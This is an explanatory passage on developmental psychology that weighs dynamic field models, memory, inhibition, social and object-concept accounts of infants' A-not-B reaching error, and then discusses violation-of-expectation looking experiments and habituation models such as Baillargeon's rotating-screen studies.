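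The modellers turn this younger model into an older one by strengthening the interactions between the layers. Their Spatial Precision Hypothesis is that these interactions grow stronger with age. But Perone and Simmering say modellers normally make this change by hand too.

So the model can simulate an older infant in at least two ways. In the simplified example, whether a peak lasts depends on the sum of the resting level, the input from the lids and the support from the neighbours. Raising either the resting level or the support could keep the peak above the threshold. Researchers probably could not tell from infants' reaches in the standard task which one had changed.

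The later hypothesis has some independent support, because modellers have used it for other tasks. In one, children see a small "spaceship" appear briefly on a plain table and then point to where it was. Children of about 2 to 4 remember it as nearer to the middle of the table than it was, while older children and adults remember it as further away. In the model, weak interactions let the middle attract the remembered position during the delay, while strong ones surround the middle with inhibition, which pushes the position away.

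The modellers predicted from this that children judging whether two positions are the same would get more precise with age, and that their bias would reverse direction. An experiment with 3- to 6-year-olds and adults confirmed both predictions. This is much better evidence than another good fit to the A-not-B error would be, since nobody had adjusted the model to produce the result. But it concerns older children and a different model, so it gives no direct reason to think that $h$ rises back from −12 to −6 in the first year of life.

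A second limitation is that the model leaves out the arm. The simulated reach is simply the direction with the most activation when the infant reaches. The model has no muscles, joints or posture, and it does not follow the hand on its way to the lid. Thelen and her colleagues emphasize that infants think and act with a body, but in the equations the body can make a difference only by changing the inputs or the trace. The model can't predict how much difference a change in posture would make until someone decides how posture enters the equations.

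Other equations can also produce the younger infant's error. The calculation for a B trial did so with a fading cue and a constant pull towards A, but no field, and the model with several layers does so too. A good match to the number of infants who reach to A and B is therefore weak evidence for a field in particular.

A field is more useful than a model with just two possible reaches when infants can also reach between A and B. In the experiment with seven wells in a row, for example, infants searched more often between A and B than beyond B, which a two-reach model can't explain. In a field, a trace at A can shift a peak at B part of the way towards A if the two are close enough, much as a fly heads between two nearby targets.

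Some findings fit the model less well. Marcovitch, Zelazo and Schmuckler found, for example, that 9-month-olds made more errors after six A trials than after eleven. In the model, the trace grows with each reach to A until it levels off, so errors should become more common with practice and then stay common. Boredom or tiredness might account for the drop in errors, but the model includes neither.

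The model also has trouble explaining why infants sometimes reach to A when the toy stays in full view at B. If the visible toy supplied a constant cue of 4, a trace worth at most 3 would lead to a reach to A only by chance. It is plausible that a still toy attracts a reach less strongly than one an experimenter is waving, but the model's defenders would need a separate measure of how strongly the still toy does so.

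## Experiments on what drives the reaching error

In some of the experiments behind the dynamic field model, infants have no hidden object to find. In *Knowing in the context of acting*, Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) left the toy out of the hiding task. The experimenter picks up the lid at A, waves it, puts it back and waits about 3 seconds before pushing the box within reach. After several rounds, she waves the lid at B instead. Both lids stay in view throughout, yet most infants go back to A. *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues, 2009) puts the usual error rate in this version at 80% for infants of 8 to 10 months, about as high as with a hidden toy.

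### What follows from an error without a toy

The lids experiment shows that infants can make the error without representing a hidden object, so an incomplete object concept is not a necessary cause. It does not show that infants lack representations of hidden objects, or that such representations play no part in the error when there is a toy.

Clearfield and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a task with two visible targets may not bear directly on how infants represent hidden objects, and that reaching to one of two places may be too simple to reveal a concept. But they also write that perseveration is not about what an infant knows or doesn't know, which the lids experiment can't establish for hidden toys.

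They don't reject representations either. They use "representations" for the small bumps of activation in the field before one becomes dominant. They say that if the same holds for hidden toys, an infant knows both the new hiding place and the old one until she has to reach. This claim is about how she settles on one place, and it is compatible with her representing the toy at B.

Diamond doubts that the lids experiment tests the same error. The two lids look alike, and an infant usually gets no reward for choosing the one the experimenter waved. Even in the Thelen group's sessions with a toy, the infant got the toy whichever lid she chose. An infant who just wants a lid to play with has no reason to prefer B, so her reach to A may not be a mistake from her point of view.

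This worry is reasonable, and the high error rate alone isn't enough to resolve it. A change that affected infants' reaches in the same way with and without a toy would be better evidence.

### Practice and distraction

The Thelen group's training makes A the easier place to reach. The experimenter first places the lid at A nearer to the infant than the lid at B, then moves it back over successive trials until the two are level. Smith and colleagues found that only 35% of infants reached to A on the first A trial without training, compared with more than 75% with it.

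The untrained infants had no old habit to overcome, and the experimenter had just drawn their attention to A, yet they did no better than chance. So the cue alone was not enough to guide a reach 3 seconds later, and practice must explain much of the later success on A trials.

Diamond's infants searched correctly on both of the first two A trials in more than 90% of her sessions, even though she had trained them at a central place rather than at A. Infants of this age can therefore search correctly at A without practice there when the hiding places are as easy to tell apart as Diamond's were. The 35% figure probably reflects the plain, closely spaced lids more than any general inability to remember a place for a few seconds.

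Smith and colleagues also tried to change where infants were looking during the delay. Phillips, Halford and Hiraki (2000), in *Infant A-not-B errors*, report that a visual distractor pulled infants' reaches towards it. Infants in these experiments also generally looked where they reached. The distractor's effect counts against the idea that an infant decides where the toy is when she sees it hidden and then acts on that decision, because her reach can still be influenced just before she makes it. But memory could also explain the result, since a distraction on one side could easily disrupt a weak memory of the other.

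In the same series, according to Phillips and colleagues, infants who had extra time to play with transparent containers made fewer errors, even though this play gave them no practice at reaching to B. They may have learned something about containers or become better at paying attention to them. Either would be hard to explain by memory of reaches to A alone.

### Standing up and wearing weights

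If the infant's memory of reaching to A is partly a memory of how the movement felt, she should be less likely to repeat it when her body feels different. Smith and colleagues tested this by having infants sit for the A trials. An adult then stood them up before the object was hidden at B and kept them standing while they waited and searched. *Dynamic Field Theory A not B*, a set of lecture slides by Schöner, reproduces a 2003 review of this work reporting that even 8- and 10-month-olds then searched correctly, as 12-month-olds normally do.

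The change gave the infants no new information about the toy, and they had reached to A as many times as other infants. A missing object concept can't explain why they succeeded. Distraction doesn't explain their success well either, because a distracted infant should choose at random. Because this experiment used a hidden toy, it also weakens Diamond's objection that the body's influence might be limited to reaching for lids.

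Standing up changes the infant's view of the box as well as the feel of her arms and legs. The new view might make it harder for her to retrieve any memory of what the scene looked like when she found the toy at A. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. It used wrist weights, which made the infants' arms feel heavier but changed little of what they saw. Infants who wore the weights on only the A trials or only the B trials did not make the error.

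These two experiments are the best evidence that a memory of the movement itself contributes to the error. But they do not exclude Diamond's explanation, because she can say that infants find it easier to hold back a practised reach when the movement feels different from the one they practised. She would then need to specify what the habit consists of, and these results suggest that it includes how the arm feels.

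### More noticeable lids and stronger cues

Infants also return to A less often when B attracts more attention. Frederick Diedrich and colleagues showed this in *The role of target distinctiveness in infant perseverative reaching* (2001). Nine-month-olds repeatedly reached for a lid at A that matched the box, and the experimenter then cued a lid at B. This lid looked the same as the one at A for some infants and stood out to varying degrees for others. As the lid at B became more distinctive, the error rate went from 78% to 83%, then 61%, then 22%.

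A slightly more noticeable lid made no real difference to the error rate, but the most noticeable one brought it well below 50%. Infants could therefore still switch after reaching to A. The result doesn't show that they remembered the cue better, because the bright lid stayed in view while they reached, and they may just have wanted it more.

Diedrich and colleagues also tracked infants' hands and found that their reaches to A followed increasingly similar paths with repetition. A growing motor memory would have this effect. But practice also makes movements more uniform in people who know exactly where they are going, so the finding shows that infants learned a movement but doesn't show that this learning caused the error.

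Clearfield and colleagues separated the strength of the cue from the appeal of the lid in a study of 108 nine-month-olds, split into six groups of 18. All the lids had plain brown tops, so they looked alike on the box. Their undersides, which infants saw when the experimenter lifted and waved a lid, were plain brown, painted with coloured stripes and dots, or fitted with flashing lights. The experimenter pushed the box forward either at once or after 3 seconds.

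The table shows the percentage of reaches to A over the two B trials, calculated from the counts Clearfield and colleagues report for individual infants.

| Underside of the lid | No delay | 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain brown | 78% | 69% |
| Coloured stripes and dots | 39% | 81% |
| Flashing lights | 39% | 33% |

With plain lids, infants made the error even when they could reach immediately. Earlier studies had generally found no errors without a delay, and most theories, including the 2001 version of the dynamic field model, gave no reason to expect them. In that version, even a full memory trace at A was weaker than a fresh cue at B. In the later version, an infant can reach only once activation passes a threshold. When the experimenter pushes the box forward, activation rises across the whole field, and if the cue was weak, activation at A may pass the threshold first.

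So an infant can make the error without forgetting the cue over a delay. She may not have noticed the cue in the first place. Someone lifting a brown lid off a brown box is not very eye-catching, and an infant who ignored it would keep reaching to A. Her correct reaches on the A trials don't show that she noticed the cue, because the experimenter had made the lid at A easier to reach on the early trials and she may have just kept reaching there.

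The delay had a clear effect only with the coloured lids. With flashing lights, 11 of the 18 infants who waited 3 seconds never reached to A on the B trials. These infants could remember a place for 3 seconds and depart from a practised reach, so it is wrong to explain the error by claiming that nine-month-olds simply can't do these things. Diamond does not claim this, and she expects fewer errors whenever the infant has something easier to remember. Clearfield and colleagues cite her unpublished finding that infants made fewer errors when the experimenter hid a cookie instead of a toy.

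A memory theorist can explain fairly easily how delay and cue strength combined, although Clearfield and colleagues argue that rival explanations would not have predicted it. On this account, a dull cue barely registers, so a delay can do little further harm. A very bright cue is still remembered after the 3-second delay, and only a cue of intermediate brightness fades in that time.

The model also predicted more specifically how errors would fall as the cue got stronger. In 300 simulated sessions for each combination of cue and delay, errors fell gradually when there was no delay. After a 3-second delay, they stayed high over a wide range of cues and then dropped suddenly. The infants' errors showed a similar pattern after a delay, but with no delay the whole drop came between the plain and the coloured lids. Three kinds of lid are too few to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one,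 especially since, as Clearfield and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how strong each cue was on the model's scale.

### Does the infant's own reach matter?

The dynamic-systems explanation attributes the error to the memory of past reaches, but the 2001 simulations did not include such a memory. Dineva and Schöner (2018), in *How infants' reaches reveal principles of sensorimotor decision making*, point out that in those simulations the cue formed a peak, which left the memory trace. If the experimenter cued A and the simulated infant then reached to B, the trace still grew at A, so the model's perseveration came from the cues the infant saw rather than from her reaches.

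They also describe a practical problem with choosing whichever direction has the most activation at the end of the delay. When they put the 2001 model into a robot, the robot kept switching between the two targets mid-movement, because small random changes could give either one more activation. In the corrected model, a stable peak forms when the experimenter pushes the box forward. This peak guides the reach until the end and leaves the trace. Unlike the 2001 model, the corrected one can also simulate an infant who reaches for neither lid.

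The correction leads to new predictions about what happens after an infant reaches to B on an A trial, which Dineva and Schöner call a spontaneous error. The reach should leave a trace at B, making the infant more likely to reach there again on the next A trial and less likely to perseverate at A later. Dineva and Schöner pooled data from several A-not-B experiments to see how infants' reaches depended on their earlier ones, and both predictions held. Spontaneous errors were fairly common, making up 22% of reaches in the infant data and 18% in the model, according to Schöner's slides.

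The cue was at A whichever way the infant reached, so memory of the cues alone can't explain the pattern, but a preference for one hand might. If B is on the right, infants who prefer to reach with the right hand would make more spontaneous errors and also do better on the B trials, even if no reach affected the next one. Experimenters usually put A on the left for half the infants and on the right for the others, which stops such preferences from favouring one side in the group average but doesn't remove them from individual infants. The wrist-weight experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the experimenters decided when each infant's arms would feel different.

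Diamond raises a more direct difficulty. Both she and Evans found that infants made the error just as reliably when they had only watched the experimenter retrieve the toy from A, with no training trials there to practise the reach. The 2001 simulations could have explained this result, since a cue at A was enough to leave a trace there. The corrected model has more trouble, because its trace grows only when the infant acts.

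The finding rules out the infant's own reaching as a necessary cause of the error, just as the lids experiment ruled out a hidden toy. The model could still explain the finding if infants plan a reach while they watch someone else make one, and the plan leaves a trace, but this would need separate evidence. A simpler conclusion is that infants remember both the movement they have made and the place where the toy has turned up, and that either memory can lead them to reach to A.

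Schöner's slides show that a robot running the corrected model can reproduce the way infants handle longer delays as they get older. With a resting level of −11, the robot turned to the correct target when there was no delay, chose about equally often between the two targets after 2 seconds, and went back to A after 3 seconds. With a resting level of −7, it was still correct after 11 seconds. The robot has no concept of a hidden object, so a fading cue and a memory of past movements are enough to produce this pattern, but the result doesn't establish that they produce it in infants.

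Spencer and colleagues used a sandbox to look for the same influence in two-year-olds, who no longer make the standard error. A sandbox has no lids to mark the hiding places, so a child can dig anywhere along it. After finding toys at A, the children searched for a toy buried at B in places shifted towards A. Two-year-olds understand that a buried toy still exists, so this kind of error does not require a defective object concept. A failure to hold back an old reach does not explain it very well either, because a child who gave in to that reach should dig at A itself. A better explanation is that the child's memory of the toy's location drifts towards the earlier location. But the experiment does not show whether the earlier memory is of a movement or of a place, and a shifted search in a two-year-old may have a different cause from a complete return to A in an infant.

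### What a hidden toy adds

The psychologist Yuko Munakata, who explains the error with a network model of memory, used both versions of the task in a 1997 experiment. Infants first reached at A for a lid with nothing under it. When the experimenter switched to B, she introduced a toy for the first time, and infants made fewer errors than when they had only lids throughout. Their history of reaching was the same in both cases, so reaching history alone does not determine where infants reach next.

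The infants may have succeeded because they represented the toy under the lid at B. Clearfield and colleagues prefer the explanation that hiding a toy is more striking than waving a lid and therefore gives a stronger cue. Their results with flashing lights show that a striking event can have this effect without a hidden object. It is hard to choose between the explanations on the evidence from these two experiments.

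In the standard task the experimenter also hides a toy at B, and infants still go back to A, so a toy at B is not enough to prevent the error if there was also a toy at A. Clearfield and colleagues suggest that retrieving a toy from under a cover may leave a stronger motor memory than picking up a visible lid. Retrieving the toy may equally teach the infant that A is a good place to find toys. In the second explanation, the hidden object contributes to the error, though not in the way Piaget proposed.

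Phillips and colleagues think an experiment by Freeman, Lloyd and Sinha (1980) provides clearer evidence that infants use concepts. The experimenters placed an object behind a screen, an upright cup or an upside-down cup. Infants made fewer errors with upright cups than with screens, and more with upside-down cups. Control experiments ruled out two other explanations, the position of the cup's opening and the difference between reaching into a cup and reaching behind it. Phillips and colleagues conclude that infants were using an idea of containment. An upright cup suggests a container, which strengthens the link in the infant's memory between the cup and the object, while an upside-down cup weakens it.

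This is a problem for an explanation that mentions only movements and visible features. Phillips and colleagues consider whether infants' greater experience with upright cups could explain the result, but find that this would require unlikely assumptions about what infants usually see people do with cups and screens.

The difference between upright and upside-down cups appeared when the experimenter moved the cup and the object together from A to B. Phillips and colleagues report no difference when she moved only the object and hid it at B, as in the usual task. The experiment gives some reason to think that infants know what cups are for and that this can affect their search, but it does not show that this knowledge affects search in the usual task.

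None of these results shows what an infant thinks when she reaches to A for a hidden toy. Ted Ruffman and colleagues addressed this in a 2005 paper, *Are A-not-B errors caused by a belief about object location?* Experiments with lids alone can't test this, since there is no hidden object for the infant to have a belief about. When a toy is hidden, what she does after the first reach is evidence of what she believed. If she knew the toy was at B and reached to A out of habit, she should turn to B when she finds A empty. If she believed the toy was at A, she would have some reason to keep searching there.

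Persistence at A would still be imperfect evidence of a belief. An infant who has forgotten the hiding at B might search A because she has no better place to look, without thinking that the toy is there. Turning promptly to B would be more telling, because it would be hard to explain unless she had kept some information about where the toy went.

### The experimenter's signals

The adult running the task normally looks at the infant, smiles and talks to her. Topál and colleagues proposed in 2008 that infants take this friendly attention as a lesson about where to look for things, and that repeated hidings at A teach them to search at A. On this view, an infant could correctly represent the toy at B and still reach to A because she has learned the wrong lesson from the adult. The proposal also explains errors infants make when the toy is in full view, which a failure to remember a hidden object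 can't explain.

Topál and colleagues tested infants in three social settings, and Dunn and Bremner report the error rates. When the experimenter communicated in the usual way, 81% of infants made the error. The rate was 48% when she sat at a right angle to the infant and did not communicate, and 41% when a curtain hid her and the objects moved through it. A theory based only on infants' reaches or their concept of objects would not explain such a large drop.

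But 48% and 41% are close to chance. Dunn and Bremner point out that it is odd for an adult to turn away silently from a baby, or for a hand to come out of a curtain. The infants may have watched the adult or the hand instead of the toy and then guessed. Topál and colleagues did not report how long the infants' runs of errors lasted, which would have helped to show whether they were guessing.

Replying for the dynamic-systems side, John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Linda Smith made a similar objection, arguing that researchers first had to establish whether social communication was affecting infants' attention. Their model allows for such an effect, because an adult's look or voice can make an infant attend more to one place, which raises activation there. In the model, this would strengthen the pull towards A even if the infant did not interpret the adult's behaviour as a lesson.

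Dunn and Bremner later made a smaller change to the social setting. They kept the usual friendly procedure but varied where the experimenter looked on the B trials, with 16 nine-month-olds in each group. Most infants made the error on the first B trial when she looked straight ahead, as in the standard procedure, but only a few did when she looked at B. When she looked at A, infants repeated the error over more trials and looked up at her more often. Guessing can't explain the improvement when she looked at B, because infants searched correctly more often than they would have by chance.

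Infants use an adult's gaze when they decide where to search, but that doesn't show that an adult's behaviour causes the standard error. Topál and colleagues hold that infants learn the wrong lesson during the A trials, but Dunn and Bremner changed the experimenter's gaze only on the B trials. A look towards B just before the reach also gives infants a new cue to B, so the dynamic field model and a memory explanation predict the same improvement.

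Other experiments limit how much of the error the social explanation can account for. In Clearfield and colleagues' experiment, the experimenter waved and tapped the lids to attract attention in every group, yet the error rate after a delay was 81% with coloured undersides and 33% with flashing lights. The wrist-weight results are even harder to explain socially, because an infant who had learned from the adult that A was the place to search should have searched there whether or not her arms felt heavier.

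## What infants' looking shows about their expectations

Researchers can't tell what an infant knows about a hidden object just from a wrong reach. Many have therefore tried to find out without a search task, usually by timing how long infants look at an event that would be impossible if the object were still there.

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces this approach to the psychologist T. G. R. Bower, who argued in the 1970s that young infants might fail to search only because they can't control their movements well enough. Bower recorded infants' eye movements to see whether they anticipated an object's return from behind a screen. Other researchers could not replicate some of his results, and some of his other results fitted Piaget's view that the infant is only continuing an action.

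### How the method works

Researchers using the violation-of-expectation method infer what infants expect from how much longer they look at an impossible event than at a possible one. In the best-known version, the experimenter first shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. Experimenters commonly stop when the infant's looking time over three trials in a row has fallen to half of what it was over the first three. The experimenter then alternates between two new events, one possible and one that breaks a physical rule. Observers who can't see the events time how long the infant watches each one, and a trial ends once the infant has looked away for 2 seconds.

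Longer looking alone shows only that the infant can tell the two events apart. To show that the infant expected a particular outcome, researchers need a control group that sees much the same movements without anything impossible happening. If the control infants show no preference, the movements alone probably didn't hold the other group's attention. Researchers then conclude that the infants in that other group knew the rule, used it to predict the outcome, and kept looking because the outcome did not match their prediction.

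Infants who have habituated to one thing usually look longer at something new. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the impossible event typically repeats a movement the infants already know, while the possible event contains a new one. A preference for novelty would therefore make them look longer at the possible event, but researchers predict that they will look longer at the impossible one.

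### A screen that passes through a box

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman introduced the method in 1985, in *Object permanence in five month old infants*. They tested 21 infants with an average age of 5 months and 12 days. Each infant watched a hinged screen swing through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge. Once the infant had habituated, the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box and continued to the floor, through the space the box should have filled, then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created the illusion with a one-way mirror and a second screen that had no box behind it.

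Infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) tested younger infants and used a control group that saw no box. In the possible event, the screen now stopped at 112 degrees. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

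| Infants | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast habituators, box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow habituators, box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, fast habituators, no box | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow habituators, no box | 20.3 | 18.3 |

The older infants looked much longer at the full rotation when there was a box in the way, and showed no preference when there wasn't. Each of these two groups had only 12 infants, and looking times varied widely.

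The younger infants as a whole showed no reliable preference, but Baillargeon noticed afterwards that those who had habituated within six or seven trials looked longer at the impossible event. A split chosen after seeing the results can easily reflect chance, so she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box. The 12 fast habituators again looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds, against 14.2 for the possible event), and the 12 slow ones again did not (23.2 against 26.4).

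### From a hidden box to a toy at B

Researchers use tests like these to study whether infants realise that hidden objects continue to exist, keep their features and positions, and obey the same rules as visible objects (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998, *Object individuation in young infants*). For the A-not-B task, the crucial question is whether infants remember which of two places an object is in.

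Baillargeon and Marcia Graber tested this in 1988 with 8-month-olds. An infant saw an object at one of two places, and screens then hid both places. After 15 seconds, a hand reached behind one of the screens and brought the object out. Infants looked longer when it came from behind the wrong screen. In a 1989 follow-up, Baillargeon, Graber and Julie DeVos found the same result after 70 seconds. In the Thelen group's sessions, infants of this age make the A-not-B error after only 3 seconds. Ahmed and Ruffman's experiment matches the search task more closely because the toy was at A before it was moved to B. Infants looked longer when the toy then came out of A.

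Spelke and Baillargeon explain such results by saying that infants represent hidden objects. When the screen hides the box, the infant keeps an internal record of a solid thing of a certain size in a certain place, and she uses it to predict that the screen will stop. When the screen does not stop, what she sees conflicts with the prediction, and she keeps looking. The same account applies to a hidden toy. The infant records that the toy is at B and notices a conflict when it comes out of A.

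Spelke suggested that infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist continuously and move along unbroken paths. Baillargeon left open the possibility that infants are born only with a way of learning this quickly. They might learn it, for example, by noticing how their hands hide objects and how objects hide their hands. On either account, an infant could have a record of the box.

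A defender of this account must also explain why infants search so badly. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman suggested that infants under about 8 months can't yet combine two actions, such as pulling off a cloth and then grasping a toy. But Baillargeon acknowledged a difficulty, since Piaget had seen infants of 3 and 4 months pull a chain to shake a toy attached to its other end.

This explanation also can't account for the A-not-B error, because an infant who makes it can uncover a well but chooses the wrong one. The representationalist therefore still needs one of the other explanations of the error, such as weak inhibition.

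There is also a simpler way to explain why infants look longer when a toy comes out of the wrong place. An infant might remember seeing the toy at B, notice that it is now at A, and look longer because the two don't match. She need not have thought it was anywhere in the meantime. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) reports that Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore made a similar objection in 1998, arguing that looking experiments may show that infants represent past events without showing that they understand object permanence.

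The screen experiment is harder to explain this way, because the box is in its old place whenever the infant can see it. The odd event is the screen's movement while the box is out of sight.

### Do infants just prefer the familiar movement?

Bogartz and colleagues explained the screen result without assuming that infants know anything about hidden objects. Infants often prefer to keep looking at an event until they have finished taking it in, and only later prefer something new. An infant who has seen the screen turn through 180 degrees several times might look longer at the impossible event because its movement is familiar and still interesting.

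To separate this preference from surprise, they wrote looking time as a sum:

$$\text{looking time} = L \pm C_S \pm C_B \pm P$$

$L$ is how long the infant looks in general. $C_S$ and $C_B$ are the effects of a change since habituation in the screen's rotation and in the block's presence, respectively. Each has a plus sign if that feature has changed and a minus sign if it hasn't. $P$ has a plus sign for an impossible event and a minus sign for a possible one. If infants prefer the familiar rotation, $C_S$ itself is negative.

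For infants who have habituated to the full rotation without a block, the equation gives

$$\text{impossible} - \text{possible} = (L - C_S + C_B + P) - (L + C_S + C_B - P) = 2P - 2C_S$$

Longer looking at the impossible event can therefore come from surprise (a positive $P$) or from a preference for the familiar rotation (a negative $C_S$), and the two test events alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

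Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants of about 5½ months to one of three events, 12 to each, and then showed every infant four events. They found that $P$ explained nothing beyond what changes in the screen and the block did. Infants who had habituated to the full rotation alone looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and at the impossible one for 13.9 seconds. This difference was in the opposite direction from Baillargeon's, but it was not reliable.

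However, the 1987 control group already makes it possible to separate the two effects. With no box, both rotations are possible, and the difference in looking time between them is $-2C_S$. In Baillargeon's data it is 15.1 − 16.2 = −1.1 seconds, so $C_S$ is about 0.6. The difference with the box is 29.2 − 17.7 = 11.5 seconds, which makes $P$ about 6.3. The same calculation on Bogartz and colleagues' averages gives a $P$ of about −0.8. Infants in the two laboratories behaved differently, and a familiarity preference that is the same with and without the box can't explain the 1987 result.

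Several details may help explain this difference. Baillargeon's infants handled the box beforehand and saw up to four pairs of test events. Bogartz and colleagues showed each test event once and used a thin foam board that the infants had not touched, so the infants may not have seen it as a solid obstacle. The first test trial also always showed a changed rotation, so longer looking on the first trial would have raised the average for those events. The statistical analysis accounted for trial order, but the raw averages do not.

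Bogartz and colleagues then divided the infants who had habituated to the full rotation by whether they preferred the new rotation or the old one. The five who preferred the old one looked longer at the impossible event, as Baillargeon's infants had. This adds little, because the researchers put infants in that group for looking longer at full rotations, and the impossible event was one of the two full rotations they counted. Their second experiment is better evidence, because they controlled how much each infant saw before the test. Infants who had three familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation than infants who had seven.

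### A field model of looking away

In *Using Dynamic Field Theory to Rethink Infant Habituation*, Schöner and Thelen (2006) took the kind of model they had used for reaching and applied it to how long infants look. The model has two connected fields. Activation in the first keeps the infant looking, and activation in the second inhibits the first and leads her to look away. As she sees an event repeatedly, inhibition builds up and she looks for less time. The amount of inhibition built up before the test affects how strongly she responds to something new. They used the model to simulate several of Baillargeon's screen experiments without giving it any knowledge of objects.

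An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the full rotation attracts looking with a strength of 10 and the shorter one with a strength of 8, because the full rotation has more movement to watch. Habituation has produced inhibition of 5 for the full rotation, of which 3 carries over to the shorter one because it looks similar. When the experimenter adds a box, both events look less like what the infant has already seen, so suppose only half as much inhibition carries over to each.

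| | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction of the event | 10 | 8 |
| Inhibition with no box | 5 | 3 |
| Net strength with no box | 5 | 5 |
| Inhibition with a box | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Net strength with a box | 7.5 | 6.5 |

This matches the pattern Baillargeon found, with no preference when there is no box and longer looking at the full rotation when there is one. Adding the same looking time to both events for the box's own appeal would not change the pattern. The example does not assume that infants treat the box as an obstacle or represent it while the screen hides it. It also shows the problem with simply adding effects together, as Bogartz and colleagues did. If the box changes how much habituation carries over, the no-box group no longer measures the effect of the rotation in the group with a box.

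Unlike the representationalist explanation, this kind of explanation predicts that infants will prefer the full rotation before they have habituated to anything, because it is simply more attractive. Susan Rivera and her colleagues reported in 1999 that infants do prefer the larger movement. But in Bogartz and colleagues' data, infants spent a total of 244 seconds habituating to the full rotation without a block and 243 seconds habituating to the shorter one with a block, showing no sign of a strong preference. The comparison is imperfect because only the shorter rotation included a block.

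On the field model, the depth of habituation should matter too. In the example, doubling the inhibition removes the preference for the full rotation with a box. On the representationalist account, an infant who understands that a solid box should block the screen should find the impossible event odd however often she has seen the screen turn without a box. The effect of three trials versus seven in Bogartz and colleagues' second experiment fits the field model better, but it could also mean that infants respond to both familiarity and impossibility.

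For the representationalist, the box's position should matter because it determines whether the box is in the screen's way, whereas in the field example it should matter only because it affects how much the box changes what the infant sees. The 1985 control experiment, with the box to one side, therefore favours the representationalist. A defender of the field model could reply that a box beside the screen changes the screen's appearance less than one behind it, but she would need to measure this separately.

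The field modellers Perone and Spencer (2013) object instead that the 2006 model and similar ones treat looking as the output of a thinking process, when infants actively explore by looking. An infant's looking partly determines what she learns, so a model that leaves this out may misjudge how much she has learned by the time the test begins.

### Traces that repeat an action and traces that stop it

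Sophie Aerdker, Jing Feng and Gregor Schöner tried to explain both habituation and perseveration in *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior*. Their model has one field that drives an action and another that inhibits it, and activity leaves a memory trace in each. The trace in the first field produces perseveration, as in the earlier model of reaching, and the trace in the second produces habituation by weakening the action.

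If both traces exist, infants should also tire of a movement. To test this, the researchers gave 76 toddlers aged 12 or 15 months a box with a lever that played Vivaldi while they moved it. Over repeated 15-second trials, most of the toddlers moved the lever less and less, and 65 of them reached the usual criterion for habituation. The experimenter then turned the box so that the lever moved up and down instead of sideways, or the reverse, and the toddlers moved it for longer. The music was the same, so boredom with it can't explain this increase. The new direction may have interested them visually, although the experimenters had made the box as plain as they could.

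Some toddlers switched hands between trials, but they lost interest just as quickly. Aerdker and colleagues conclude that habituation affects the intention to move the lever, not the movement of a particular arm. This contrasts with the A-not-B experiments in which wrist weights were enough to stop infants from repeating a reach.

In their model, the excitatory trace builds up with a time constant of 200 steps and the inhibitory trace with one of 600. After 200 steps of strong, continuous activity, the excitatory trace is at about 63% of its maximum and the inhibitory trace at 28%. After 1,200 steps, they are at nearly 100% and 86%. The model also makes inhibition strong enough to outweigh excitation once both traces are well established. A simulated infant therefore tends to repeat an action at first and to prefer a new one later.

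This could explain why 9-month-olds erred less often after eleven A trials than after six, which the earlier reaching model could not explain. By the eleventh trial, inhibition of the reach to A may have caught up with excitation. It would also explain why infants in looking experiments sometimes prefer a familiar event early on and a new one later. But Aerdker and colleagues say that their lever experiment does not show that the excitatory trace grows faster. They assumed this because it fits the shift from familiarity to novelty in other tasks. The toddlers in the lever experiment were also older than most infants who make the A-not-B error.

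### Controls, other measures and the dispute over the method

Some violation-of-expectation experiments are much harder to explain by habituation than the rotating-screen experiment. Margoni and colleagues describe one in which 5½-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short rabbit could pass below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it. Neither rabbit appeared there, and infants looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit. Another group was first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and two short rabbits in the same positions. This suggested an explanation for the tall rabbit's absence from the window, that one rabbit had stopped behind the screen and another had come out. This group looked equally long at the two events.

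Both groups saw the same test events, so the events alone can't explain why only one group looked longer at the tall rabbit's event. Seeing pairs of rabbits may have changed how novel the events looked. But the infants had seen both tall and short pairs, so a field modeller would have to explain why seeing them reduced looking at the tall rabbit in particular.

Another experiment had no habituation trials. Infants of 4½ months looked longer when a hand released a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box. A trace from earlier trials could not have produced the longer looking. But the box was in view throughout, so this result supports the method more than the claim that infants represent hidden objects.

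Across many experiments, how infants habituate predicts how long they look at something visually new but not how long they look at an unexpected event. Age predicts how long they look at an unexpected event but not at something visually new. If both kinds of looking came from the same build-up of inhibition, one would expect habituation to predict both. These results suggest that expectation has its own effect on looking, though they don't show what caused the looking in any particular experiment.

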